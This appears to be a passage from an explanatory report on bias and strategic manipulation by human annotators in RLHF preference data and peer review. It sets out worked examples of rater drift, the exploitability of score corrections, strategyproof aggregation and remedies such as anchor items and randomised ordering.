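Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause such a change in the choices used to train reward models. For example, annotators who see distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a sustained change of this kind a *rater state shift*.

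Suppose people would normally choose the more comforting of two answers half the time. A fifth of the choices come from annotators under strain, who choose it 65 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is then

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rate of 0.50 implies equal rewards, and a rate of 0.53 implies a gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. A reward model that fits these choices would therefore score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. Collecting more choices under the same conditions doesn't remove this gap, because the pooled rate settles at 0.53.

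Training can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the shift multiplies a language model's odds of giving the comforting answer instead of the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

Averaging would not remove the shift even if the annotators' choices were independent. Correlation between their choices can also make the shift much harder to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1, one choice from each annotator gives only about as much information as 48 independent choices. The standard error of the pooled rate then rises from about 0.016 to 0.072, while the shift is still 0.03.

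An offset for each rater wouldn't capture this bias, because the bias favours one kind of answer over another. It may also appear only for certain topics or only late in a shift.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. It does not measure an effect, and its numbers are illustrations. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate content or label unsafe material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. An audit would need records that public datasets usually lack.

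| Records | What they could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Rater identifiers and the time of each choice | Whether the same person's choices change during a session or over several months |
| Earlier assignments and distressing content seen | Whether changes follow exposure |
| Time on task, breaks, workload and available support | Whether changes follow working conditions |
| Employer, region and schedule | Whether people who work under the same conditions change together |
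| Prompt topics, model versions and changes to the instructions | Whether something other than the raters changed |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study of three training stages of one public language model. It would measure features such as how early an answer acknowledges the user's feelings. They point out that this could show that the model's style had changed, but not that the annotators' state caused the change. An experiment like the one with filmed students would be more direct. Developers could show annotators the same pairs of answers early and late in their shifts, with the order varied at random.

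Some evidence suggests that unstable ratings don't simply average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency shouldn't move averages that far. But removing annotators also changes whose opinions count, and the result is not evidence about stress.

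### Raters who respond to the correction

A rater who knows how the correction works can exploit it. Suppose a reviewer gives four papers scores of 5, 5, 5 and 8, and the organisers subtract each reviewer's mean. The mean is 5.75, so the last paper's corrected score is +2.25. If the reviewer wants that paper to win, they can lower the other three scores to 1. The mean then falls to 2.75, and the last paper's corrected score rises to +5.25 even though its original score is still 8.

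Estimating severity from shared papers has the same weakness. If other reviewers' scores stay the same, lowering three scores by 4 points makes this reviewer look 3 points stricter on average, and a full correction adds those 3 points to the favourite. Shrinkage limits the gain. If the chair subtracts only a third of the estimated offset, the favourite gains one point.

Standardising removes the advantage in this example, because the last paper gets 1.73 under both sets of scores. In other cases, a reviewer can still raise a paper's standardised score by scoring dishonestly. If the reviewer's honest scores are 4, 5, 6 and 8, the last paper's standardised score is 1.52, and the reviewer can raise it to 1.73 by giving the other three papers the same score.

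In RLHF, annotators can try to influence what the final model does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a reward for each person and then combine the rewards. Its proof uses an example with two people and two features, which are unnamed in the paper and called detail and warmth here.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
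|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to person 1, who wants only detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to person 2, who wants only warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if person 1 pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Person 1 gains 0.25 by misreporting, and person 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

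Raters can also gain by exaggerating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses ordinary RLHF, where the choices are anonymous. If people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a person almost always gains by answering as if their preferences were stronger. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 point would choose it 73 per cent of the time, but could pretend to prefer it by 2 points and choose it 88 per cent of the time. Exaggerating even more would help that person further, so there is no best amount to exaggerate.

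These theorems show what annotators could gain, but not how often paid annotators try to manipulate a model. Many would have neither the motive nor enough knowledge of the method. The Telegram appeals to rate Community Notes are a more concrete example of people coordinating their ratings to get a result they want.

### What resistance to manipulation costs

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k annotators can't guarantee more than 1/k of the total benefit that the best policy would provide.

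The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want something different from everyone else, or the two options may both be poor. The bound describes the worst case, so the loss could be much smaller when people mostly agree.

Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating how much weight each person gives to each feature, then using the median weight for that feature. Suppose three people's weights for warmth are 0, 0.2 and 1. If the first person reports −1 instead of 0, the average falls from 0.4 to 0.07, but the median remains 0.2. Their full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

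This method is approximately strategyproof if developers can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. The example with detail and warmth violates that assumption, because the more detailed answer is also colder. Many real choices probably involve similar trade-offs.

Even when the assumption holds, the method needs a lot of data. The most a person can gain by misreporting shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. The bound on the group's loss has one term proportional to 1/√k and another proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of people. Recruiting four times as many people therefore halves the first term but quadruples the second. To keep the second from growing, each person would have to make sixteen times as many comparisons.

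A median can encourage misreporting when people have different aims. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a system that repeatedly adopts the median of people's feedback on each prompt. A person whose honest answer could not be the median can report one closer to the others' so that it might be. In equilibrium, everyone reports the same value, which may be nobody's real opinion. The total loss can then grow with every round, even if one person's honest feedback would have been right throughout.

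### Comparing the remedies

The remedies for moving standards address different problems, and none covers all three of those in the table.

| Remedy | One rater drifts | All raters drift together | A rater misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat anchor items | Measures the change | Measures the change | Fails if the rater recognises the anchors |
| Randomise order and assignment | Spreads the effect across items | Spreads the effect across items scored in the same period | Makes it harder to target an item |
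| Let severity vary over time | Estimates the change if raters overlap | Works only if raters score the same items at different times | Gives little protection |
| Take the median | Limits the effect | No protection | Limits the effect under some conditions |
| Train raters | May help | May help | Little protection |

The most direct remedy is to have raters score the same anchor items again later. An old film or essay doesn't change, so if a group gives it a lower score than before, the group has become stricter. This works only if the raters don't remember their earlier scores.

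Anchors can measure a group's drift more precisely than an individual's. In the simulations of filmed examinations described earlier, a single mark had a random error of 2.35 points. If one examiner marks four films early on and again later, the average change has a standard error of 2.35 × √(2/4) = 1.66 points, which is more than the 1.3-point drift that Yeates and colleagues found. With 44 such pairs of marks from the whole group, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

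The best interval between checks depends on how fast the offsets move. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for how often to evaluate an AI agent, and the same reasoning applies to raters. If a check costs c, the variance of the drift grows by q per week, and each unit of squared error costs κ per week, the best interval is about √(2c/(κq)) weeks, provided the checks are precise. With c = 200, κ = 1,000 and q = 0.1, that means a check every two weeks. If the variance grows four times as fast, it means a check every week. Language models' offsets instead tend to jump when a company releases a new version, so the models should also be checked after each release.

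Randomising the order takes less work and doesn't require anyone to measure the drift. Large examinations often run several cycles of students one after another. If examiners become 1.3 points stricter between early and late performances, a student who is in the late cycle at all 12 stations loses 1.3 points per station compared with a student who is always early. If each student is instead assigned to early or late at random, separately for each station, drift typically moves a student's average score only about 0.19 points away from the mean for all students. Yeates and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which students change cycles from one day to the next. Randomisation would still leave the mean about 0.65 points lower than if all performances were early, so students could still fail a fixed pass mark because of the drift.

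Models that let a rater's severity change over time depend on how the organisers assign the work. Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one rater score part of every batch and that two raters score some of the same batch. This helps an analyst distinguish the effect of a new reviewer from a change in the agent. However, each batch contained new interviews, so if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve. Having the reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August would test for this. Uto's design avoids the problem because different raters marked the same essay on different days. An analyst can treat the same rater on different days as separate raters, and the shared essays link all the days.

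The median is useful when a few scores are extreme or dishonest, but the evidence for it here is theoretical. It discards some information when the raters are honest. For three raters with independent, normally distributed errors, the median has about 35 per cent more variance than the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists other defences, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging and labels that record more than a single choice. Such voting rules can also change which answer wins when everyone is honest, so developers would need to decide whether they want that.

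The evidence for training is weakest. Several months before the film study, the examiners had practised marking filmed performances and discussed their scores, but they still gave lower scores late in the sequence. The study had no untrained group, so the drift might have been larger without training. Training can also make an existing correction outdated.
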